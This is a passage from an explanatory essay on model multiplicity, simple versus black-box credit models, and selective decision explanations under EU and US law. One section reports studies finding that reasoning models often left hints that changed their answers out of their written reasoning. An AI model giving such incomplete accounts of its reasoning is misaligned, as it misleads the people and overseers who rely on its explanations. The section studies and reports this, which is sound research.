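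A large ratio matters because a class with many good models probably includes some simple ones. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, illustrate this by treating the simple models as a random sample of the complex class. If 1% of the complex models are good, a sample of 500 has a more than 99% chance of including a good one. They acknowledge that the random sample is artificial. Their more realistic argument requires every complex model to have a simple one close to it. Nobody can check directly whether a good simple model exists for future cases, but a large Rashomon set in the training data is an encouraging sign.

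Noise can also enlarge the Rashomon set when the analyst keeps the same model class. Semenova and colleagues flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets and listed every good tree up to a depth of 4. The number of good trees rose on average. The trees also disagreed more with one another in most datasets, though not in two that were probably noisy already. The researchers proved only that an upper limit on this disagreement rises, and they acknowledge that the link between label noise and the Rashomon set is supported mostly by experiments. They have a direct proof for ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, but it concerns noise in the inputs, not the labels.

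Some of the extra models may just fit the noise. *REALITrees* (2026), a paper on choosing the most useful cases to label, treats this as a problem and tests whether its method can still find the real pattern among these models.

### How small the models can get

None of this determines how much simpler a model can be at a given level of noise. Boner, Chen and colleagues, in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, answer this for an analyst who minimises the error rate plus a penalty λ for each unit of complexity, such as each end point (or "leaf") of a tree. Random flips change a model's error rate from L to (1 − 2ρ)L + ρ. The added ρ is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect which one is best. Dividing the rest by 1 − 2ρ shows that minimising the penalised error on noisy data is equivalent to using cleaner data with a penalty of

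λ / (1 − 2ρ)

If the analyst subtracts 1 percentage point of accuracy for each leaf and noise randomly flips 30% of the labels, the effective penalty is 2.5 points per leaf. A leaf that corrects 2% of cases is worth adding without the noise but not with it. Boner and colleagues prove that the best model under noise is either as complex as the best model without noise and equally accurate on the cleaner data, or simpler and less accurate on those data.

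How much that loss of accuracy matters depends on where the noise comes from. If chance affects whether borrowers repay, the complex model's extra detail does little to help predict what they will do. But if clerks recorded some repayments as defaults, the borrowers' real behaviour still follows the cleaner pattern. The three-feature model would then be 5 points worse at predicting that behaviour, but only 2 points worse on the noisy records. Semenova and colleagues cite estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real datasets are noisy, and mention clerical errors as one likely source.

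Real loan records provide good evidence that small models can be about as accurate as complex ones. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) discuss a dataset from the American credit-scoring company FICO, with 23 features of people's credit histories and whether they defaulted. An eight-layer neural network predicted default correctly 72.2% of the time, logistic regression 73.1%, and a two-layer scoring model that they consider interpretable 73.8%. These figures varied by about 2 points between test samples, so the models were practically tied. A single tree with seven leaves, whose complete rule has only six questions, reached about 72%. FICO had released the data for a competition to explain black boxes (models too complicated or secret for people to follow), and the organisers thought that no accurate interpretable model existed.

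In a presentation, Boner and colleagues list decision trees that match black-box accuracy on eight datasets about crime and credit. The trees have between four and ten leaves.

### Problems with little noise

Breiman believed that accuracy and simplicity usually conflict, and called this the Occam dilemma. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that the conflict generally disappears if the outcomes are noisy enough and simple models can approximate complex ones well. She thinks Breiman saw a conflict because his simple models were too limited. He used linear models and trees from a 1984 program that chose each question without optimising the tree as a whole. She counts any model that fits on a sheet of paper as simple, including optimised trees and generalised additive models (GAMs), which add up a separate curve for each input.

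Rudin recalls that Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, had already told Breiman much the same thing. Hoadley found that his models with 27 to 36 characteristics all performed equally well on new cases, and his scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman thought this was an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm. A scorecard with 27 characteristics still has more than four times as many lines as the invented lender's table, so its users might want a selective explanation.

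The argument gives much less reason to expect a simple model when there is little noise. Rudin gives the example that an image of a chair always contains a chair. She puts computer vision and language in this category and accepts that enormous neural networks dominate both. Rudin and colleagues add that the Rashomon set can be extremely small when labels follow a complicated rule without noise. A simple model may still exist. For example, almost any method can recognise the handwritten digits in the standard MNIST dataset, where the classes are far apart. But an analyst can't infer from the level of noise that a simple model exists.

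They would make interpretable models the default for many high-stakes decisions, except when the black box is 100% accurate, nobody needs a reason for the decision, or there is no practical way to build an interpretable model. Their example of the first exception is detecting lesions in medical images. These exceptions narrow the recommendation but do not extend the argument to images or text.

Language does not fit neatly into Rudin's division. She defines a noisy problem as one where the outcome is random given the input. Predicting the next word is noisy in this sense, because the same opening words can continue in many ways, yet the best models for it are huge. Language seems to combine noise with a complicated pattern, and there is enough text to learn much of that pattern. Noise therefore favours a simple model only when a complicated one would gain little or when there are too few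 records to learn the complicated pattern. The length bound that Suzuki and Wang proved for complex environments also concerns the complicated part of the output, not the random part.

Noise in the bank's records of defaults can justify replacing the black box with a short model, but it doesn't make a short explanation of the black box more faithful, because the black box's own outputs are exact and follow a complicated rule. Rudin and colleagues point out that approximating a model one has already chosen will therefore usually involve a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy.

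Some recent work favours keeping the black box. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares predictors built from explanations of a black box against a GAM. It uses AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The black box scored 0.917, the GAM 0.900, and the predictor built from SHAP explanations 0.895. The paper concludes that an accurate black box with explanations performs well, and that its results count somewhat against Rudin's position. The GAM is less accurate here, but its explanation describes the whole model that makes the decisions, while the SHAP explanations leave out some of what makes the black box better.

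Interpretable models can also take more work. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a philosophical discussion, notes that matching a black box's accuracy requires building much subject expertise into the model. Rudin's experience suggests that experts can contribute this knowledge more easily when they can read the model. When her team predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York, complex methods did no better than logistic regression, and power engineers who could understand the simpler model helped find problems in the data.

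### Equally good models that rely on different inputs

The many good models for one dataset can have very different explanations. Rudin and colleagues compared four kinds of model on the FICO data, including a support vector machine, which separates the classes with a curved boundary. They scrambled one input at a time and measured how much the loss rose.

| Model | External risk estimate | Recent enquiries | Share of revolving credit in use |
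|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Support vector machine | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Two-layer scoring model | 1% | 8% | 0% |

A bank using the logistic regression would tell many applicants about their use of credit, while one using the two-layer model would tell them about recent enquiries, and both explanations could be faithful to their models. Such differences can also arise within one kind of model. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) describes how neural networks trained with different random seeds can perform almost equally well, and even make identical predictions, but give conflicting importance to the inputs.

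A complete explanation of one model therefore includes details that another training run would not reproduce. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set. It cites research in which a feature's attributions had opposite signs in models with nearly the same accuracy, and in which advice on reversing one model's decision failed for another. For language models, it proposes constraining the Rashomon set during training so that the resulting model has a more readable structure.

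Another answer is to report only what the good models share. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) lists several ways to do this, such as reporting the range or distribution of each input's importance across the good models, or finding the inputs that consistently rank above others. In the lender example with 30% noise, all eight good models use missed payments, income and utilisation, and none of the other three features is in all eight. At 40% noise, only missed payments and income are in every good model. This is a principled way to select causes when the question is about borrowers in general.

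The range can be unstable, however. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) resampled a simulated dataset of 124 cases 500 times with replacement. The number of good models per sample varied from ten to over ten thousand. In one sample, the range for one input included zero, so some good models didn't need it, but in another sample every good model relied on it heavily.

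For each sample, their method finds all the good models and calculates how important an input is to each of them. It then averages the resulting distributions, giving each sample equal weight. In four simulations where the researchers knew the true rule, the method distinguished all the relevant inputs from the irrelevant ones. Its intervals contained the true importance 95% of the time in new datasets, while each of the other methods in this test failed almost completely for at least one input.

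Donnelly and colleagues then looked for genes associated with high levels of HIV RNA in infected cells, using 14,614 cells from two donors and the 100 most promising variables. The gene LINC00486 ranked first, with a 78.4% probability of having some importance in a good model. No earlier study had linked it to HIV, though it can activate a protein that helps regulate the virus. The older method of reporting a range would have been inconclusive, because the range included zero in 96.2% of the samples. Most of the other variables had very little importance, so biologists could leave them out of expensive follow-up experiments.

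The result is still a hypothesis. Two donors may not represent other patients, and a gene can be useful for prediction without being a cause. The theory behind the method also assumes that models whose errors resemble those of the true process rely on the same inputs as that process. Oh and Jin argue that accurate prediction doesn't reveal how the world produces outcomes, which is a reason to doubt this assumption in general. The method is also limited to model classes whose Rashomon set a program can find, which in 2023 meant decision trees, linear models and some close relatives.

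### The model that made the decision

An average over good models can leave out the causes of an actual decision. Consider an applicant with no missed payments but the worse value on all five other features. He scores −1, so the original lender refuses him. A better value on any one of those five would have got him the loan, even on recent enquiries, which is worth only one point. With 30% noise, an explanation limited to the features that all good models share would omit three of the five, namely years at address, credit history and recent enquiries.

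The decision on this applicant came from one model, so that model's peculiarities belong in the explanation of his refusal. They are still causes of the refusal even if another training run might not reproduce them. That possibility is also useful to know, because it could give him grounds to complain that the decision was arbitrary. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) studies this problem in predictions of reoffending, where noisy outcomes allow many equally accurate models. It notes that variation in the training data or the learning procedure can also cause the arbitrariness.

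The lender could instead adopt the three-feature model, which would approve him and give every decision a complete explanation of at most three lines. This would change who gets a loan, whereas shortening an explanation affects only what people know. The new rule would approve about 2.2% of applicants whom the old one refused, and refuse about 2.8% whom it approved. An applicant it refuses might have a record of missed payments and high utilisation, but also a good income, a long credit history and many years at the same address. Her complete explanation wouldn't mention the length of her credit history or her time at that address, because the lender would no longer count them.

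## Omitted causes in decisions that people contest

A lender can explain every refusal completely if it adopts a short rule, but if it keeps a longer one, it has to choose what its letters leave out. Its interests in that choice may conflict with the applicant's. The applicant may want to correct an error, improve her chances or challenge the refusal, while the lender may want to avoid complaints, keep its rule from competitors and stop people from manipulating their scores. Readers can infer a lot from a short explanation if the explainer is trying to help them, but the same inferences can mislead them if the explainer isn't.

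### Motives for leaving out a cause

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) discusses explanations that highlight a few features of a decision and withhold the rest. One reason to withhold features is that a full list could overwhelm the reader. Businesses also like such explanations because they protect trade secrets and make a model harder to game. But choosing what to disclose gives a business power over the applicant, which it can use in her interest or its own. A lender that buys its scores from another company may also leave out features because it doesn't know what went into the scores.

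These motives lead to different omissions. A lender that only wants to be brief will drop the smallest causes, such as the single point for recent enquiries. An ignorant lender might drop a large cause without realising it. A lender protecting trade secrets will tend to hide causes that competitors haven't discovered, however large they are. A lender that fears gaming will hide the features that people can change without becoming better borrowers. For example, a cardholder can reduce her utilisation by getting a higher credit limit, without paying off any debt. A lender protecting itself will hide whatever would embarrass it or help an applicant sue.

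An applicant usually can't tell from the letter why the lender left out some causes of its decision. She could learn more by asking for the other causes. A lender that was only being brief has no reason to refuse, and one with a real trade secret could still show its rule to a court in confidence. A lender hiding something unlawful has the most to lose from showing its rule to a court.

Fear of gaming is also partly a sign of a poor model. Barocas and colleagues argue that a lender can prevent gaming only by using features that help cause the outcome. If a feature makes people more likely to repay, the lender should want applicants to improve it.

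### Two true reasons that mislead

Suppose the lender tells the applicant that it refused her because of her card utilisation and recent enquiries. Both are true causes, and she lost 5 points for the first and 1 point for the second. But the probabilities of refusal show that they are a poor guide to the decision.

| Features held at her values | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Utilisation, recent enquiries | 35% |
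| Missed payments, income | 94% |

Most applicants with her utilisation and enquiries get their loans. The letter is an even worse guide to what she should do next. If she reverses both features, she gains 12 points and scores −3, so the lender refuses her again.

Any of four smallest sets of changes would have got her the loan:

- a clean payment record
- a higher income and lower utilisation
- a higher income and a longer credit history
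- lower utilisation, a longer credit history and fewer enquiries

The letter gives her only two of the three changes in the last set. She can't tell from it that a third is missing, and she may spend months paying off her cards before she finds out. She would probably also assume that the lender had named its main reasons, because people who are trying to explain something helpfully usually do.

### What EU law requires

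The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what this phrase means. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

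The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain its assessment. The company replied that trade secrecy allowed it to withhold anything beyond what it had already told CK. It had told her, among other things, that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found in 2019 that this explanation wasn't enough. When CK tried to enforce that ruling, the city of Vienna decided that the company had already met its obligation, and she went to court again.

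The information the company had given CK was brief and, more seriously, suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive at least her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert thought the company should also give her a list of the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

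The CJEU held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that CK can understand which of her data it used, but the court did not adopt the expert's list. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result. It added that a company must explain even a complicated computation, and that this company must explain why the actual assessment differed from the result it had given her.

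A company that believes some of the information is a trade secret or includes other people's personal data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret, but the CJEU held that such a blanket exclusion conflicts with the GDPR. The CJEU does not decide the dispute itself, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), so the Vienna court had to apply the ruling to CK's case.

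The judgment seems to require an explanation that covers nearly all the inputs, but not in much depth. If the invented lender's decisions came under the GDPR, a letter that mentioned only missed payments would probably fail, because the applicant couldn't tell that the lender had also used her income and address. The six-line table would probably pass even though it contains the whole formula, because the court objected to formulas that people can't understand, and this one is easy to understand. A model with thousands of inputs is a harder case, because a list of them all would hardly be concise.

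The suggestion about different data also leaves the company a choice. The lender could tell the refused applicant about any of the four sets of changes, and the CJEU did not require companies to describe more than one. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which proposed explaining decisions by the changes that would have reversed them, notes that several varied explanations are often more informative than the single closest one.

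*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, calls the judgment a welcome first step. It notes that consumers still have no direct right to learn how agencies weight their data if the agencies claim secrecy. It also argues that the judgment matters for the EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, which covers automated assessments of whether borrowers can repay.

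Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people another right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that score creditworthiness, when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. The organisation must explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken", wording that openly allows a selective explanation. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, so it could matter most when an employee makes the final decision and the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions don't apply. The Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect in stages, so applicants may not yet be able to rely on Article 86.

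### The US rule of principal reasons

US law calls for a selective explanation when a lender refuses credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, the lender must give the applicant its specific principal reasons or tell her how to request them. Cohen notes in *Lenders that turn down a credit application must say so*, a guide for consumers, that a lender can't just cite its internal policies or a failure to reach the qualifying score.

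The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for the regulation, sets no fixed number of reasons in its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, but considers more than four "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". The lender may give only reasons it actually considered or scored, and it may not leave out any principal reason. It doesn't have to explain how a feature counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

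The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that uses a credit score to disclose up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of enquiries is one of them. If the refused applicant's score had come under this rule, she could have learned about all five features that counted against her. The CFPB says that disclosing these factors doesn't replace giving the principal reasons, because a lender may refuse someone for reasons other than the credit score.

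The comment describes two acceptable ways to choose principal reasons. The first finds the features on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average for people whose total was at or slightly above the passing minimum. The second uses the average for all applicants instead. In the next table, the first method uses applicants with a score of 1, the lowest passing score in the example. The last two columns are for the lender that uses the same rule but specialises in poor credit, with missed payments in 90% of its applications.

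| Points below average | Original lender, just passed | Original lender, all | Poor-credit lender, just passed | Poor-credit lender, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 8.8 | 14 | 0.7 | 2 |
| Income | 4.5 | 6 | 7.7 | 6 |
| Utilisation | 3.8 | 5 | 6.4 | 5 |
| Credit history | 1.5 | 2 | 2.6 | 2 |
| Recent enquiries | 1.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |

At the original lender, both methods select missed payments, income, utilisation and credit history. The letter named only utilisation and enquiries, so it would almost certainly break the rule, even though both reasons are true.

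The poor-credit lender could comply and still omit the most useful fact. Missed payments are so common among its applicants who just passed that they tie with recent enquiries for fourth place among the reasons for rejection. A letter giving the rejected applicant four reasons could therefore list income, utilisation, credit history and enquiries but not missed payments, although a clean payment record alone would have got her the loan. This can happen because, as Barocas and colleagues point out, neither method compares the applicant with the threshold. They add that nobody outside the industry can be sure that lenders use these methods.

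On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew two guidance circulars about these letters (*Withdrawn Guidance*). One dealt with the notices that lenders still owe when they use complex algorithms, according to Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*. The NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, explains that the withdrawals did not change the statutes, regulations or official interpretations. Lenders with complicated models must therefore still give specific reasons.

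### What short lists of reasons assume

Barocas and colleagues distinguish two purposes of a short explanation. Principal reasons are the factors that counted most against the applicant, which she arguably deserves to know whether or not she can change them. Counterfactual explanations identify what she should change. The refused applicant can't erase her missed payments, so practical advice would be to raise her income and reduce her utilisation, but this leaves out the 14 points she lost for them.

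Advice of this kind relies on assumptions that Barocas and colleagues think people easily overlook. The first is that changing a feature corresponds to a definite action. Someone who wants a higher income has to choose an action, such as looking for a better-paid job, asking for a raise or working more hours, and each option may affect other features. A new job could raise her income but reset the length of her employment, and a lender that counts both might refuse her again. Waiting for a raise improves both features, so she might need a smaller increase in income than the one in the explanation.

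Leaving out features that counted in the applicant's favour is a particular danger, because a letter has no obvious reason to mention them. Suppose the lender truthfully tells a refused applicant that a higher income and a longer credit history would have raised her score to +1 and got her the loan. A few years later she has both, but she moved house for the better-paid job. Her time at her address now subtracts 3 points instead of adding 3, so she scores −5 and the lender refuses her again.

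The second assumption is that the data can show which change is smallest. To compare a raise with an extra year in the same job, software needs a common scale, which it usually derives from how much each feature varies among applicants. A year of employment might count as much as $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's, so the two lenders could give the same person different advice. Neither figure measures how hard the changes are for that person. Longer hours may be easy for some applicants but impossible for someone caring for a sick relative.

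Explanations also tend to treat the loan as the applicant's only goal. A person who needs better health insurance shouldn't stay in her job just to improve her credit score. But a higher income would help her in many ways besides getting her the loan, so it may be worth pursuing even when another change would be easier.

Finally, the advice assumes a stable model with simple effects and only two outcomes. Lenders often retrain their models, so the rule may change while the applicant follows the advice. A feature may help only within a certain range, as when a model favours people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more. Lenders also set interest rates, so a lender could tell an applicant how to qualify for an expensive loan without telling her that different changes would get her a cheaper one. Barocas and colleagues warn that a lender might choose which rate to explain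 based on its own profit.

A lender could give an applicant better advice if it knew more about her health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because she would have to give up her privacy to receive an explanation meant to give her more control over her life. She might reasonably share this information with a lawyer, who has a legal duty to act in her interest, but a lender generally has no such duty.

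These criticisms apply more strongly to advice than to statements of what counted against someone. They also don't show that a complete explanation would always be better advice. With all six lines of the table, the applicant would see that her address matters, but she wouldn't learn which changes she could make or whether the rule would stay the same.

### Hiding a protected attribute

When a decision depends on race and several other features, a short explanation can hide discrimination without saying anything false by naming only the other features. Barocas and colleagues note that this can happen without any intention to deceive. Software that searches for changes an applicant could easily make will leave out race because nobody can change it, and the applicant may then believe that the decision depended only on things under her control. Someone who does want to hide the role of race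 can choose among many true explanations that don't mention it.

A letter may also name a feature that stands in for race, such as a postcode, without giving the reader any reason to suspect discrimination. One letter usually can't show whether the lender discriminates, because that requires comparing how the lender treats many people who differ in race but are otherwise similar.

US regulators have recently narrowed what counts as discrimination in credit decisions. The National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) describes an April 2026 rule under which Regulation B no longer imposes liability for unequal effects. A neutral feature now violates the regulation only if someone designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage people based on a protected characteristic. Greenberg Traurig's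 *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) gives the effective date as 21 July 2026 and notes that courts may not accept the agency's interpretation. Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026) reports that a lawsuit against the rule was still in progress in late August and that Illinois has adopted its own standard on unequal effects in credit decisions.

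The change makes omissions matter more, because an applicant who suspects that a lender used a proxy now needs evidence of the lender's intent, and a list of four features contains almost none.

### Omissions in language models' written reasoning

The explanations that language models write for their own answers are often selective too. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, examined GPT-4's responses to 200 instructions that they thought would benefit from an explanation. At least two of three raters found an explanation in 137 of the responses, and at least two agreed that the explanation listed contributing factors in 79 of those. No two raters agreed that any of the 137 was misleading, for instance by arguing for a wrong answer.

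This is reassuring only about the text, not the computation that produced it. An explanation of why eating less beef helps the climate might mention methane and leave out deforestation, but that omission concerns the causes of climate change and needn't reveal anything about what caused the model's output. The raters saw only the instructions and responses, so they couldn't check for hidden causes of the output.

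Researchers can test whether a model's explanation omits a cause by adding a cause themselves. They ask the model the same question with and without a hint. If the hint changes the answer, it is a cause of that answer, and they can check whether the explanation mentions it. Kunz and Kuhlmann cite an early experiment of this kind by Turpin and co-authors (2023), in which superficial biases in the prompts affected the models' answers but the explanations never mentioned those biases.

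Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) repeated the test on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The hints included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the hint appeared in the reasoning an average of 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Both models date from early 2025, so these rates may not apply to current models.

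The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. The test shows only that the written reasoning was incomplete, which isn't enough to infer self-protection. But the consequences for a reader are similar whatever the reason for the omission. If a lender used such a model to assess applications, pages of sensible reasoning about income and debt could leave out the input that changed the decision.

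The test detects only omissions of causes that researchers thought to add, so a model that mentions every hint might still omit causes that nobody has tested.

### Comparing safeguards

Disclosing how much a short explanation omits can make it less misleading. The refused applicant's six features moved her score by 31 points in total, ignoring signs. The letter about utilisation and enquiries accounts for only 6 of these, and disclosing the other 25 would alert her at once that it left out most of what moved her score. A letter naming missed payments, income, utilisation and credit history would leave out only 4.

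The figure can still falsely reassure people. At the poor-credit lender, the features moved her score by a total of 19 points from the lender's average. A letter that named everything against her except missed payments would omit 5 of those points, 2 for the missed payments and 3 for her years at her address, which counted in her favor. That is only about a quarter of the total, but one of the omitted features could have reversed the decision by itself. The lender should therefore also list the smallest sets of changes that would have led to approval.

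Barocas and colleagues think that, at the very least, decision makers should have to disclose how they generate their explanations. An applicant who knew that the poor-credit lender had compared her with people who just passed, most of whom had missed payments, would be more likely to interpret the letter correctly. They also mention a proposal by Wachter and co-authors to treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise. If the applicant makes the changes, the lender must give her the loan even if its model has changed since. A lender that told her to fix only her utilisation and enquiries would then have to approve her at −3, so misleading advice would harm the lender as well as the applicant.

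Layered explanations give readers a short answer first and more detail if they ask for it. The refused applicant could start with a letter, then request the six-line table, and finally use a program that shows how her score would change with different entries. This suits a lender that only wanted to keep its explanation short, and it would also let a suspicious applicant check the letter against the table. But the applicants who most need the table may never request it, because a misleading letter gives them little reason to doubt what they were told.

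Layers work less well when the lender wants to keep its model secret. Barocas and colleagues warn that people could reconstruct a model from enough varied explanations or experiments with such a program. The invented lender's rule is particularly easy to copy. Anyone who knew that the score was a sum could work out the rule from seven scores, one for a starting set of entries and one for each feature switched by itself. Lenders that fear copying or gaming would probably resist letting applicants experiment this freely.

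Giving full records to auditors avoids that conflict. The lender keeps each applicant's entries, the version of the model, any random draw and the letter it sent. An independent auditor can then rerun the decision under a duty of confidentiality. The CJEU chose a similar arrangement for disputed trade secrets, which are sent to an authority or court. An auditor could check whether letters regularly omit the largest causes, and compare similar applicants of different races to look for discrimination that no single letter would reveal. If a language model wrote the reasons, the auditor should rerun that model with suspected causes removed, because its written reasoning may omit them.

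Even with records, an applicant still needs a letter she can use to decide what to do next week, and somebody has to inspect enough records to make lenders expect to be caught. Barocas and colleagues suggest considering a legal duty to give explanations in the applicant's best interest, like the duty lawyers owe their clients. Records would make this duty easier to enforce, because an auditor could compare the reasons in a letter with the other true reasons the lender might have given. Barocas and colleagues also want research on what people do after reading these explanations, such as studies that follow applicants who were refused at first and succeeded later.
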